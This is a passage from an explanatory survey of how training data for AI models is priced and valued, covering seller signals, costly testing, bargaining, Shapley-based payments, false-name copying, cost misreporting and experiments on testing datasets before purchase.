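units of computing, where b measures data quality. Suppose b is 2 for good data, 1 for bad data, and 1/2 for the free public data the developer would otherwise use. Solving 99% of tasks takes 9 units with good data, 99 with bad data and 9,999 with public data. The good dataset therefore saves 9,990 units and the bad one 9,900. No sensible seller with an 80% signal would risk losing a sale worth 9,900 to get another 90, so it asks 9,900 and the developer keeps the 90 whenever the data are good. At a target of 90% the gap is only about 7. How far this carries over to real models depends on the formula, under which the value of good data grows without limit as z approaches 1.

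Kartik and Zhong (2023), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, study sellers who post a price under many assumptions about who knows what. When the seller's cost is the same for good and bad items, as it is here, the problem is ordinary monopoly pricing. They show that extra information does not harm the seller as long as the buyer knows more, but the buyer's share can vary widely. In the example, the developer's average gain could be anything from 0 to 1.5, depending on what the seller knows.

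Their analysis also shows that a developer can do better with an imperfect test than with a perfect one. Suppose the seller has no signal, and the developer's test proves 80% of good datasets to be good but is inconclusive for all other datasets. A dataset with an inconclusive result is worth 5 to the developer on average. The seller does best by asking 5, which the developer always accepts, and the developer gains 2 on average. If the test were perfect, the seller would ask 10 and the developer would gain nothing.

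In a later, fuller version of their model, He and colleagues allow for sellers who foresee refusal. These sellers can judge their data's quality only from its production cost, which tends to be higher for better data. As the number of sellers grows, competition drives prices towards cost, and the developer keeps gaining because some datasets are much better than their prices suggest. Part of this gain would probably exist even if sellers knew their data's quality perfectly, since sellers with enough similar rivals have to cut their prices anyway. The benefit of having many sellers is therefore the paper's safest conclusion, though it depends less on sellers' ignorance than the paper implies.

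### When testing costs money

In an appendix, He and colleagues drop the assumption that tests are free and keep the asking prices at 8.8 and 5.2. The developer sees the prices before deciding whether to test. If it buys without testing, it breaks even on average, so any profit has to come from testing.

Suppose one fee covers tests of every dataset. With five sellers asking 8.8 and five asking 5.2, the developer would pay up to 3.62 for the full set of results. It would first look for good data among the cheaper datasets, and turn to the expensive ones only if it found none. The results are worth more when good data would save more computing power, so a developer will pay any fixed fee if its planned model is ambitious enough. But pilot runs probably cost more for a more ambitious model, which would weaken this conclusion.

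If the developer pays for each test separately, it may not look for underrated data at all. A test is worth making only if it costs less than

μ × (1 − μ) × Δ

where μ is the chance that this dataset is good, given its price. With even odds the limit is 0.96 for cheap and expensive datasets alike. If 70% of all datasets are good, the limit is 1.40 for the cheap ones and 0.52 for the expensive ones, so a developer who pays 1 per test examines only the cheap ones. If only 30% are good, the limits switch places. The same developer then tests only datasets whose owners are confident, and the hidden gems stay hidden.

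Costly testing would also change prices, because confident sellers would have to leave the developer a little of the value. At a price of 10, the developer has no reason to pay for a test, since it would gain nothing even if the data were good. If a test costs 0.4, a seller with a good signal has to lower its price to 9.5, so that the developer's 80% chance of gaining 0.5 covers the cost.

### When the two sides bargain

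Most data deals involve negotiation, so He and colleagues also try a rule in which the price depends on bargaining power:

price = cost + θ × (expected value − cost)

Here θ runs from 0, where the developer has all the power, to 1, where the seller does. At θ = 1/2, the seller gets 4.9 after a good signal and 3.1 after a bad one. The developer now also buys some bad datasets and gains 3.09 on average. At θ = 1, the developer's average gain is back to 0.96. He and colleagues conclude that even the strongest seller can't remove the developer's advantage, because the seller bargains over what it believes the data are worth.

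But this rule, like the asking prices, counts the seller's income as if every deal went through, although the developer refuses to buy when the data turn out to be worth less than the price. A seller with all the bargaining power who allowed for this would insist on a price of 10 or 4. The developer would keep 0.60, or nothing if the seller's signal were right less than two-thirds of the time.

The appendix also allows for a negotiating seller to learn from the developer's behaviour. If a developer opens talks only over good datasets, any seller it contacts knows that the dataset is good and can hold out for 10. The developer might have to negotiate over some bad datasets as well to prevent this.

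### What the seller should do before showing a sample

He and colleagues do not model the decision to show a sample, but their setting suggests that showing one can be a mistake for the seller. The developer can run its tests on the sample, while the seller learns nothing unless the developer shares the results.

Suppose the developer can't test the data without a sample, the seller has no signal of quality, and the seller names the price. If the seller provides no sample, both sides value the data at 7. The seller asks 7, always makes a sale, and earns a profit of 6. If the seller provides a sample, the developer learns the quality, and the seller's best price is 10, which the developer accepts half the time. The seller's average profit then falls to 4.5, even if the developer gets evaluation-only access.

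A seller whose signal is right 80% of the time can use it to decide whether to provide a sample. After a good signal, it should provide one and ask 10, for an expected profit of 7.2. After a bad signal, it should show nothing. The developer will infer that the signal was bad and pay only 5.2, but the seller's profit of 4.2 is still more than the 3 it could expect if it let the developer test the data.

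Many developers won't buy untested data, and a seller who has to provide a sample gains by learning about its data first. The seller's average profit is 4.5 with no signal, 5.1 with a signal that is 80% accurate, and 6 with perfect knowledge, so a perfect test would be worth up to 1.5 to a seller with no signal. The seller could hire a laboratory to run the pilot training, or train small models itself.

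He and colleagues recommend third-party certification and public benchmarks for much the same reason. They fear that owners who never receive more than their costs will stop producing good data. Their model can't show this because it fixes the mix of good and bad datasets in advance. However, *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* reports theoretical and empirical evidence that exploitative pricing drives high-quality annotators out of the market.

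Third-party grading helps here by informing the seller, so the grade can stay private and the developer doesn't have to trust it. But a partial grade may not help the seller. Suppose a grader certifies slightly more than half of the good datasets and gives no information about the rest. A seller with no other signal asks 10 for certified data. Without a certificate, the chance that the data are good is just under a third, so the seller asks 4. The seller's average profit is still about 4.5, the same as without grading, while the developer's gain rises from nothing to about 1.5. Sellers therefore need grades that also distinguish among the uncertified datasets.

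Competition between buyers can make up for a seller's not knowing how good its data is. If two developers have both tested the data and compete for an exclusive licence, they will bid the price up to about 10 for good data and 4 for bad. In the procurement auctions described earlier, the sellers compete instead. The seller should find the second bidder before the first one sees any data. If only one developer has tested the data, the other will bid cautiously, because it would mostly win datasets that the first had rejected. The licence also has to be exclusive, since developers who can both have the data have no reason to outbid each other.

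A seller could instead share the sample only if the developer agrees to return the test results. Developers have an obvious reason to resist. But in *Cost over Content*, Madarász and Pycia (2025) find that in a large class of trading situations, informed buyers choose the cheapest information process, whatever it reveals. If that applies to data sales, a standard contract that returned the scores to the seller might last, as long as opting out cost the developer something.

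## Payment by measured contribution to the model

In the economic models so far, the buyer and seller agree on a price before the buyer trains on the data. The buyer could instead train first, measure how much the AI model improved, and pay for the improvement. A seller of bad data would then gain little by hiding its quality, and a seller of good data would have less need to prove it. But an AI model usually learns from many datasets at once, so somebody has to decide how much of the improvement each one caused. Data valuation methods do this by assigning each dataset a share of the trained model's performance.

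### Two ways to measure a contribution

Let v(S) be what a model trained on the datasets of a group of sellers S is worth to the buyer, and let N be the group of all n sellers. The *leave-one-out* rule pays seller j the performance that the model would lose without its dataset:

v(N) − v(N without j)

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing joint winnings, is the average gain that a seller brings over all the orders in which the sellers could arrive:

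φ_j = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out seller j. The fraction is the chance that exactly the sellers in S arrive before j if all sellers arrive in random order.

Suppose sellers A and B have identical data, worth 12 to the buyer whether it gets one copy or both. Removing either dataset changes nothing, so leave-one-out pays each seller 0. The Shapley value averages each seller's contribution over both orders of arrival. The first to arrive contributes 12 and the second contributes nothing, so each gets 6. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) uses a similar example to reject leave-one-out because it pays nothing for useful data.

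Leave-one-out has the opposite fault when datasets complement each other: it overpays. If A has recordings and B has the transcripts, the two might be worth 12 together and nothing apart. Removing either one loses all 12, so the rule pays each seller 12, a total of 24 for data worth 12. Shapley payments are again 6 each. They always add up to the value of the combined data, which makes them better suited to dividing a fixed sum.

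The Shapley value is the only rule that pays out the full value, pays interchangeable datasets equally, pays nothing for useless ones, and pays for several tasks the sum of what it would pay for each. Calculating it exactly requires a model for every possible group of sellers, which is over a million models for 20 sellers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimate it by averaging each seller's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which sellers could arrive.

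### How a rival's data change what a seller shares

Data from different sellers usually overlap only in part. Suppose the earlier buyer, who has 10 records and pays $1,000 for each unit of variance removed, can buy from two sellers with 50 records each. If only one of them sells, its records are worth $8,333. If both sell, each receives $758 under leave-one-out and $4,545 under the Shapley value.

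Free samples from a rival have a similar effect. If one seller gives the buyer 10 usable records, the other seller's 50 records are worth only $3,571, even before the first seller has sold anything.

These losses affect who takes part. Suppose A and B each spend 1 to prepare their identical datasets. Under leave-one-out, a seller that expects its rival to take part should stay out, because it would be paid 0 and lose the 1 it spent. It is sensible for only one seller to supply the data, for 12, because the second copy is useless. Under the Shapley value, both take part and are paid 6 each, so the 1 spent on the second copy is wasted. Leave-one-out therefore discourages redundant data, but a seller that cannot tell what others will offer risks being paid nothing.

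Paying by measured contribution also makes it riskier to publish usable data. If a seller posts its whole unique dataset, worth 12, and a stranger submits a copy, the original seller's pay falls to 6 under the Shapley value and to 0 under leave-one-out.

### Entering the same data twice

A seller can also copy its own data. If A enters its dataset under two names, the marketplace receives three identical datasets and pays 4 for each. A gets 8 instead of 6, and B gets 4. With ten names, A would get almost 11.

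Leave-one-out gives no such reward, because three identical datasets are each worth 0 under that rule. But it does reward splitting data that are useful only together. If A divides its recordings into two halves and the model needs both, each half earns the full 12.

Splitting also raises a seller's payment under the Shapley value. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that a seller in this position raises its share from a half to two-thirds, which in this example is again an increase from 6 to 8. It also proves that no rule can both pay each reported name its exact Shapley value and make false names unprofitable in every case.

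Agarwal and colleagues prove a related result about copying. If the marketplace pays out the full 12, treats identical datasets equally and can't tell who owns them, it has to pay 4 for each of three copies. To stop copying, a marketplace must therefore check identities, pay out less than the full value, or treat some identical datasets differently.

The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights every group of other sellers equally, does not guarantee that the full value is paid out. In both examples, A still receives 6 in total under two names, and less under three. But A's second name would cut B's pay from 6 to 3, so a rival's copying can still reduce an honest seller's pay.

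### A penalty for similar data

Buyers don't need samples in the marketplace that Agarwal and colleagues design. For example, a logistics company submits a forecasting task and bids $1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy. The marketplace trains a model on shops' foot-traffic data, adding noise to the data if the bid is below its current price. It charges the company for the improvement in accuracy and divides the money among the shops. The company receives predictions without seeing the data.

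To discourage copying, the marketplace multiplies each seller's Shapley value by

exp(−λ × total similarity to the other datasets)

where the similarity of two datasets runs from 0 to 1. Setting λ to the natural logarithm of 2 halves a seller's pay for every identical dataset on the market:

| | A's pay | B's pay | Not paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, one name each | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley, A uses two names | 8 | 4 | 0 |
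| With penalty, one name each | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| With penalty, A uses two names | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The penalty removes the gain from copying, but it also leaves two honest sellers with half of what they got before. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) criticises it for this reason. The cuts can be severe in a market with many sellers. A shop whose foot-traffic data has a similarity of 0.3 to that of each of ten other shops would keep only an eighth of its Shapley value, even if nobody had copied anything.

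Agarwal and colleagues reply, in effect, that the penalty falls only on sellers whose data resembles other sellers' data. Sellers of unusual data keep their full pay, so the rule encourages sellers to bring information the market lacks. This defence is fair if similar data is redundant, but it may not be. Two shops' records may look alike mainly because both are busy at lunchtime, while the small differences between them improve the forecast.

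### A fee for every name

Ohrimenko and colleagues avoid the penalty by making every seller a buyer as well. Each participant submits training data along with its own task and pays for the improvement on that task, so a seller that enters twice has to pay twice.

Suppose hospitals A and B can each classify 60% of cases correctly alone and 90% with their data combined, and each percentage point of improvement costs $1. Each deposits $40, the price of a perfect model, and gets $10 back because the joint model reaches only 90%. The hospitals contribute equally, so they split the remaining $60 evenly. Each receives $30, which covers what it paid, and has a better model.

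If A enters under two names, three participants pay $30 each. The formula gives half of the $90 to A's two names and half to B. A pays $60 and receives $45, so copying costs it $15.

The formula is a Shapley value in which a group's worth includes the accuracy of its model and each member's improvement. The proof that copying is never profitable assumes that copies leave the model unchanged, that extra data never hurt, and that a dataset is worth more when others are present. In the hospital example, the last assumption fails because the first dataset adds 60 points and the second adds only 30, but copying still loses money. Ohrimenko and colleagues say that this assumption is sufficient but not necessary.

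An experiment tested the assumption about copies with ten participants who each held 1,000 images of one handwritten digit. When one participant entered up to 50 copies of its images, overall accuracy fell only slightly.

Honest participants do not lose pay when their data resembles other participants' data, but they must want a model themselves. The scheme therefore suits hospitals better than it suits the suppliers of AI laboratories. A labelling company or a newspaper archive has no classification task to submit and would be paying for an improvement it can't use.

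### Grouping copies together

Burnat and Davidson propose that the marketplace group datasets that look like copies or close variants, then calculate payments for each group instead of each seller name. In their tests on artificial classification tasks, sellers who entered copies under false names earned 1.74 times their honest pay under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times with grouping.

The marketplace must still decide how to divide the money within a group. In the running example, A's two copies and B's honest dataset are all in the same group. If the marketplace splits the 12 equally by name, A still gets 8. Burnat and Davidson's guarantee requires a division that false names cannot influence. When honest sellers happen to hold the same data, the marketplace probably has to check who they are to meet that requirement. Checking for similarity also fails to detect a seller that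 splits its data into parts that don't resemble each other.

Two other proposals each handle part of the problem. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) protects against sellers who divide a fixed dataset among shell companies, but not against sellers who add paraphrased copies. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) values datasets in the order they were produced, so exact copies earn nothing and don't reduce the original seller's pay. This would let sellers publish data with less fear of copying, as long as the marketplace has a reliable record of who produced it first.

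### Sellers who misstate their costs

Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (later retitled *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*), find another weakness in both rules. It concerns the costs that sellers report, such as the cost of collecting data or the loss of privacy, and does not directly concern samples. In their model, a market operator knows how much the data help the buyer and asks each seller for its cost. The operator then chooses how much data to take from each seller to maximise the buyer's benefit minus all reported costs.

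In an invented example, q units of data are worth 12q − q²/2 to the buyer, and each of two sellers can supply q units at a cost of q²/2. If both are honest, the operator takes 4 units from each, worth 64 in total. Without seller A, it would take 6 units from B, worth 54. Leave-one-out pays A the difference of 10, which leaves A a profit of 2 after its cost of 8.

If A claims twice its real costs, the operator takes 2.4 units from A and 4.8 from B. B replaces part of what A no longer supplies, so the buyer's benefit falls by only 3.52, and A's pay falls by the same amount. A's real cost falls by 5.12, so the false report raises its profit to 3.60. The Shapley value also depends on reported costs and has the same weakness. In a simulation with one buyer and three sellers, Fan and colleagues found that a seller with a true cost of 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under the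 Shapley value.

Their remedy is Roger Myerson's payment rule, which also lies behind the virtual costs described earlier. It pays a seller its reported cost plus what it could have gained by exaggerating, so the seller has no reason left to exaggerate:

| A's report | Leave-one-out pay | Profit | Myerson pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10.00 | 2.00 | 20.00 | 12.00 |
| Twice the true cost | 6.48 | 3.60 | 12.96 | 10.08 |

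Fan and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest rule that keeps sellers honest without making them trade at a loss. They call it optimal for the buyer, but that is true only if the buyer requires honest reports. In the example, Myerson payments to both sellers total 40, leaving the buyer 24 of its 64. Under leave-one-out, the buyer would keep more, about 31, even though both sellers would settle on reporting about 1.6 times their true costs.

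Payments that keep sellers honest about their costs can also exceed what the data are worth. Suppose two datasets are worth 12 together and nothing separately, and each costs 1 to supply. Each seller could claim a cost of up to 11 before the purchase stopped being worthwhile, so the rule pays each of them 11, or 22 in total. This cannot happen when data have diminishing returns, so the buyers can cover the payments. Fan and colleagues leave open the case of complementary data, which are worth more together than separately.

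The rule fails in a more basic way if the buyer's benefit is also private. Suppose data worth 12 to the buyer costs the seller 5. To keep the buyer honest, its price can't depend on the value it reports, and the standard efficient rule charges it the seller's cost, 5. By the same logic, the seller must receive the buyer's value, 12, so a third party would have to supply the missing 7. Fan and colleagues prove that no rule can keep both sides honest, let both refuse a losing trade, work without outside money and still produce every worthwhile trade. A rule that meets the first three conditions may lose almost all the gains from trade. This problem probably applies to AI laboratories, which know far more than their suppliers about how much a dataset helps their models.

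### Fairshare pricing

*Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* avoids this problem by assuming that everyone can see what each dataset is worth. Sellers set their prices first. Developers of language models then choose the datasets that give them the greatest benefit minus price, within their budgets. With a single buyer, the seller's best price, which the paper calls the fair share, is the lower of the buyer's benefit and budget.

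The study claims that a buyer who pays this price gains in the long run because sellers who get less leave the market. In one of its examples, a dataset is worth 2 to the buyer in every period, the budget is 1, and the buyer values each period at 95% of the one before. If a seller's chance of staying equals the price divided by the fair price, as in the study's market simulations, the buyer's total gain is:

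| Price each period | Buyer's gain per sale | Chance that the seller stays | Buyer's long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 10% | 2.1 |

This result depends on the small budget. If the buyer could afford 2, the fair price would be 2 and the buyer would gain nothing from any sale, however long it lasted, so it would do better to take the data once without paying. The formal proof excludes this case by requiring the data to be worth more on average than the fair price.

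The exit rule matters as much. A seller who receives half the fair price has a 50% chance of leaving after each sale, even if the payment is well above the seller's costs. If sellers instead stayed whenever the payment covered their cost of 0.2, a buyer paying 0.2 would gain 36, compared with 20 from paying the fair price.

The main experiments simulate two buyers and ten sellers over 100 periods. In each period, every seller offers 300 training examples from existing sets of medical, mathematical or physical-reasoning questions. The buyers use the data to improve small open language models. The experiments compare the fair price with half that price, a random lower price, and a fixed price equal to a tenth of the data's average benefit.

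The low fixed price helped buyers at first, but sellers left and the supply of data collapsed. The fair price gave sellers the highest profits and the well-funded buyer the greatest long-run benefit. The poorer buyer did worse at first and gained only later. The training runs are real, but sellers left because of the assumed exit rule, so the experiments cannot show how human annotators respond to low pay.

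### Can valuations be open?

Fairshare pricing needs valuations that are accurate and that both sides accept. The researchers tested several ways of estimating an example's value, including simple text similarity. The method with the best balance of performance and computation checks whether training on the example would change the model in the same direction as training on the test questions. Its estimates had rank correlations with the results of actual retraining of 0.54 for mathematics and 0.42 for physical reasoning. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size puts two random examples in the right order about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing.

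Even an exact calculation depends on the test questions. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that Shapley values change with the noise in the validation set and with how well that set covers borderline cases, even when the data come from the same source, so a buyer who chooses the test can influence the price. But if the test is published in advance, sellers can tailor their data to it. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that a seller may raise its measured value by discarding data that do not match the validation set. Payment by contribution can therefore encourage sellers to withhold data that would be useful elsewhere.

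The fair price also depends on the buyer's budget, which the model assumes sellers know. In the example above, a buyer who convinced the seller that its budget was 0.5 would pay 0.5 without driving the seller away, and would gain 30 in the long run instead of 20. Open valuations are therefore of limited use to a seller if the buyer can hide its budget.

A marketplace could measure a dataset's value without revealing the data, as the protocol by Wang and colleagues does. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* describes a similar calculation that needs no trusted third party. It also describes a version that uses Shapley values to divide the value among several sellers when the model is a simple nearest-neighbour classifier. In the paper's model of a sale at a posted price, sharing the measured value before the sale benefits both buyer and seller. A test score would then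 replace the free sample, though the parties would still have to agree on the test.

### Fixed fees, accepted items and revenue shares

Few data deals use Shapley values, but simpler contracts also differ in how closely pay follows results. Suppose good data are worth 10 to a buyer and bad data are worth 4. Half of all datasets are good, and sellers can bargain for half of what the buyer expects to gain. Each dataset has 100 records, of which the buyer would accept 90 if the dataset is good and 30 if it is bad.

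| Payment | Good seller | Bad seller | What a good seller gains by proving quality first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 for each accepted record | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Half of the buyer's actual gain | 5 | 2 | 0 |

A fixed fee gives the good seller the strongest reason to offer evidence before the sale, and the bad seller the strongest reason to withhold it. Hold-up reduces the benefit of offering a sample if the buyer can keep it. In Zheng, Tian and Li's model, a good seller that competes with the buyer may do better by selling only part of its data. None of the models covers what happens after signing, but a seller with a guaranteed fee presumably has little reason to report a fault it discovers later.

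With pay per accepted item, the seller can rely on the buyer's inspection instead of providing a sample. It can also deliver in small batches and wait for payment before sending the next, much as the agent in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model sells her proof in pieces. However, Ohrimenko and colleagues warn that a fixed price per data point encourages sellers to gather large amounts of poor or fake data unless something controls quality. For example, if a fake record costs 0.005 to make and has a 20% chance of earning 0.05, it earns 0.01 on average, so the seller profits by sending as many as it can.

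The buyer may be dishonest too. A buyer that can keep rejected records has a reason to reject good ones, as in the auction by Hu and colleagues. Sellers should respond by showing less data at a time. A graded score may work better than a pass mark. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) bases payments on a statistical comparison of the submitted data, so that each seller does best by submitting all its data unaltered, provided the others do the same. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025) lists the behaviour such payments must discourage, including hiding data and editing its description to make it look better.

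A revenue share reduces the need to prove that data is good, because the seller earns less if it is bad. A seller's willingness to accept a share is also evidence of quality, as in Anton and Yao's model of an inventor who takes payment only if the product succeeds. If a buyer offered a choice between a fee of 3.5 and half the gain, sellers with good data would take the share and those with bad data would take the fee. A buyer who understood this would cut the fee to 2. Some sellers may still need to show a sample, because training on useless data wastes the buyer's computing power even if the data cost nothing.

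An appendix to the Fairshare study models a royalty for developers who are short of cash or unsure how well their model will do. The royalty pays for a whole collection of datasets, so the developer needs a rule for dividing the money among the sellers, and the problems of copying and overlap return. Sellers also have to trust the developer's accounts, so more of the disclosure has to come from the developer.

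A revenue share could remove hold-up if it counted the sample as part of the sale. In the earlier example of 100 records with 10 given away, the parties would measure improvement from the buyer's original variance of 10 rather than from the 5 it reached with the sample. The seller would then earn a share of the full $9,090 instead of a share of the remaining $4,090. This is an inference from the variance formula. The arrangement works only if the buyer signs before receiving the sample, because otherwise the buyer can keep the ten records and refuse the deal.

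## Computer experiments on how much of a dataset a buyer must see

Most of the economic models assume how much a buyer learns from a sample, but researchers have also tried to measure it in computer experiments. The buyer gets part of a dataset in some experiments, tests data it can't keep in others, and gets blurred copies in one. Researchers trained real models on real taxi trips, photographs and restaurant reviews, but they invented the prices and the sellers' behaviour, so the experiments don't show how sellers act when money is at stake.

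### Testing whole datasets before buying

A buyer choosing among 16 datasets has 65,535 possible combinations and would have to train a model on each to be certain of finding the best one. In *Try Before You Buy*, Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2020) asked how well a buyer could do with far fewer tests. Their buyer has evaluation-only access, through either test results that the marketplace publishes or a sandbox where the buyer can run its model.

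The experiments compared two ways of testing. A buyer who tests singly tests each of the 16 datasets once, on its own, and buys the one with the highest value minus price. To estimate what the next dataset would add, the buyer lowers that dataset's solo result by how far the last purchase fell short of its own solo result. A buyer who tests jointly returns to the marketplace after every purchase and tests each remaining dataset together with those already owned, which takes at most 136 tests.

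Suppose, as an invented example, that each dataset costs 0.1 and perfect accuracy is worth 1. Datasets A and B are near copies, and either alone gives 60% accuracy. C alone gives 40%. A and B together give 62%, while A and C give 80%, as do all three. A buyer who tests each dataset alone buys A and then B, because B did better than C. B adds only two points, so the buyer expects little from C and stops with a profit of 0.42. A buyer who tests datasets jointly sees that C would add twenty points to A, so it buys A and C and makes 0.60.

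In the experiment with real data, the buyer wants to forecast hourly taxi demand in Jefferson Park, a district of Chicago. The sellers are the city's 15 largest taxi companies and an invented sixteenth that combines all the others. Their records cover 11.1 million trips from the first eight months of 2019. The forecasting model trains on six weeks of trips and predicts the next two. With the best data, its accuracy is about 0.90. The researchers set the buyer's income equal to the model's accuracy.

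When prices were unrelated to usefulness, both ways of testing earned more than 90% of the profit of a buyer who knew all 65,535 results. Simulated buyers who tested nothing did worse, whether they picked affordable datasets at random or bought the most data they could for their money. Company size was a poor guide to usefulness because the big companies mostly work in other parts of the city. When larger datasets cost more, profits fell faster as prices rose, but testing still did better than not testing.

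Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris also ran simulations with artificial datasets. When each extra dataset added less value than the one before, or the same amount, joint testing matched the best possible profit and single testing stayed above 90% of it. Buyers who tested nothing made less than half the best possible profit once the full catalogue cost more than it was worth, and some lost money. They bought too much because they couldn't tell when to stop.

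Testing works less well when datasets are worth more together than apart. Suppose recordings and their transcripts are worth 0.8 together and nothing apart, and each costs 0.2. Each fails every test on its own, so a cautious buyer purchases neither and misses a profit of 0.4. The algorithm has a setting that lets the buyer risk a temporary loss, which here would have to be a quarter of the 0.8 it might gain. In the simulations where data became more useful in combination, joint testing fell short of the best possible profit but still beat the alternatives.

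The taxi result comes from one district, which the researchers chose because a good forecast there needs several companies' data. Prices also stay fixed while the buyer tests. A real seller who learned that the buyer still needed its trip data would probably charge more.

### Forecasting from a sample

Those tests used complete datasets. A buyer with only a sample has to guess how its model would perform if trained on the rest. In *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport*, Kang, Sahu and colleagues (2023) developed a method for a buyer who gets a free sample from each of several sellers and must decide how much to buy from each.

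The buyer first trains models on different mixtures of the samples. For each mixture, it measures accuracy and the *optimal transport distance*, which is roughly how much the training examples would have to change to match the examples the buyer cares about. The buyer then fits a simple formula to these results to predict the accuracy of mixtures it hasn't tried. In the simplest version, the formula is a straight line, and about 15 training runs are enough to fit it.

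The researchers tested the formula by leaving out every mixture in which one chosen source made up at least 55%, then predicting the results for those mixtures. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Data | Straight-line version | Version with more parameters | Four rival formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 to 28.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 to 6.0 |
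| Larger photographs (ImageNet-100) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 to 4.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.7 to 7.5 |

Predicting a larger purchase takes one more step. Accuracy often rises in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so two points are enough to draw the line. If A(N) is the accuracy with N examples, and the buyer has predictions for two small sizes N₀ and N₁, then

A(N) = [A(N₁) × ln(N/N₀) − A(N₀) × ln(N/N₁)] / ln(N₁/N₀)

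If a mixture gives 48% accuracy with 667 examples and 50% with 1,000, the formula predicts about 61% with 10,000. Small errors in the first two accuracies can change the prediction a lot, because the two known sizes are close together and the target size is much larger. If the accuracy at 667 examples were 49%, the prediction would drop to about 56%.

Even so, the predictions were good. In one experiment, three sellers of partly mislabelled photographs each released 1,000 images. The more flexible version of the method predicted accuracy for purchases of 2,000 to 10,000 images with an average error below two points. When the images to be purchased had no labels, the largest error was still under ten points. In another experiment, the buyer wanted 50,000 images from ImageNet-100. The mixture the method chose gave a more accurate model than any rival method's choice, and Kang and colleagues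 put the improvement at 3%.

These samples are large, though. In the ImageNet experiment, each source released 10,000 images, so with three sources the buyer saw 30,000 images for free before choosing which 50,000 to buy. A buyer who is allowed to keep such a sample has little need to pay for more, which is the hold-up problem again. In the worked example, the first 1,000 records give 50 of the 61 points. The method also assumes that sellers draw their samples honestly at random, and the researchers leave dishonest sellers to future work.

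A much smaller sample may be enough if the buyer only needs to rank sellers. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces*, trained a program to predict from a set of records how accurate a model trained on them would be. They report that free samples of 4% were enough to train the program well, and that a buyer could hardly train a model for its real task on so little data. They suggest that sellers start by sharing about 1% and share more only if the program does badly on their own data.

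Most of their tests used 10% samples from 40 to 60 simulated sellers, whose data the researchers had spoiled to different degrees. The program tended to rank sellers with less noisy data higher, with a correlation of more than 0.5. That is good enough to avoid the worst sellers, but it would be an unreliable basis for setting a price.

### Paying to look at blurred reviews

A seller can also release all of its data in a form too blurred to be much use at first, then charge for every further look. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs, 2025) studies this in a model called the Information Disclosure Game. The seller is a data union, an organisation that pools its members' data and bargains for them. The buyer wants to predict whether readers will find a Yelp review helpful.

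The researchers are concerned about members whose reviews turn out to be worthless to the buyer. If members are paid by the measured value of their reviews, these members get nothing, even though the buyer had to examine their reviews to find the good ones. The researchers call this the hidden cost of data valuation, and under the game's rules, the buyer pays for it.

The union first decides how much noise to add to each release and how many times the buyer may query each review. The buyer then tries to reach a target accuracy with as few queries as possible, and the union wants to make that minimum as high as possible.

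A language model turns each review into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. Every query returns the numbers for one review with fresh random noise added, and the buyer averages the copies it has collected. At the noise level in the experiments, the standard deviation of the remaining noise works out as follows:

| Copies averaged | Noise in each number, as a share of that number's full range |
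|---|---|
| 1 | 141% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 25 | 28% |
| 100 | 14% |

A single copy is therefore nearly all noise. The buyer's model labels a review based on the most similar reviews it has, so it can still work when positions are only approximate, as long as helpful reviews lie near other helpful ones.

The researchers used 8,000 Yelp reviews for training, 1,000 to check progress and 1,000 for a final test. The target was 69.6% accuracy on the reviews used to check progress. They then tried several strategies for the buyer.

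One buyer queried the same random subset of the reviews in every round. Over ten random orderings, the buyer reached the target within 100 rounds only when the subset was nearly the whole dataset.

Another buyer queried every review in every round. It estimated each review's Shapley value from the averaged copies and trained only on the highest-ranked reviews. It reached the target with as little as the top 10% of the reviews. It needed about 10 rounds to identify the valuable reviews reliably, and about 25 rounds to succeed when it kept the top 60%. Selecting reviews early and querying only those gave no consistent advantage.

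The buyer has to look at the whole dataset to find the useful 10%. To end up using 800 reviews, it must first collect about ten noisy copies of all 8,000, or 80,000 queries in total. The result therefore doesn't show that a seller can reveal just a tenth of its data and expect that to be enough.

A third buyer chose one review at a time using a bandit algorithm, which balances returning to reviews that have helped before against trying neglected ones. It reached the target reliably unless it did no exploring or was limited to fewer than about 20 queries per review. Below that limit, its occasional successes were often luck. Higher limits also led the buyer to spread its queries more evenly across members. The researchers conclude that a union should guarantee every member a minimum payment.

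In one run with a limit of 50 queries per review, a model trained on the bandit's noisy averages reached 69.9% accuracy on the final test, compared with 66.0% for a model trained on the original reviews. The bandit may have concentrated on reviews that helped and neglected those that did harm, since the noise itself is unlikely to have improved the data. Chance may also have contributed, because this was one run from a grid of settings.

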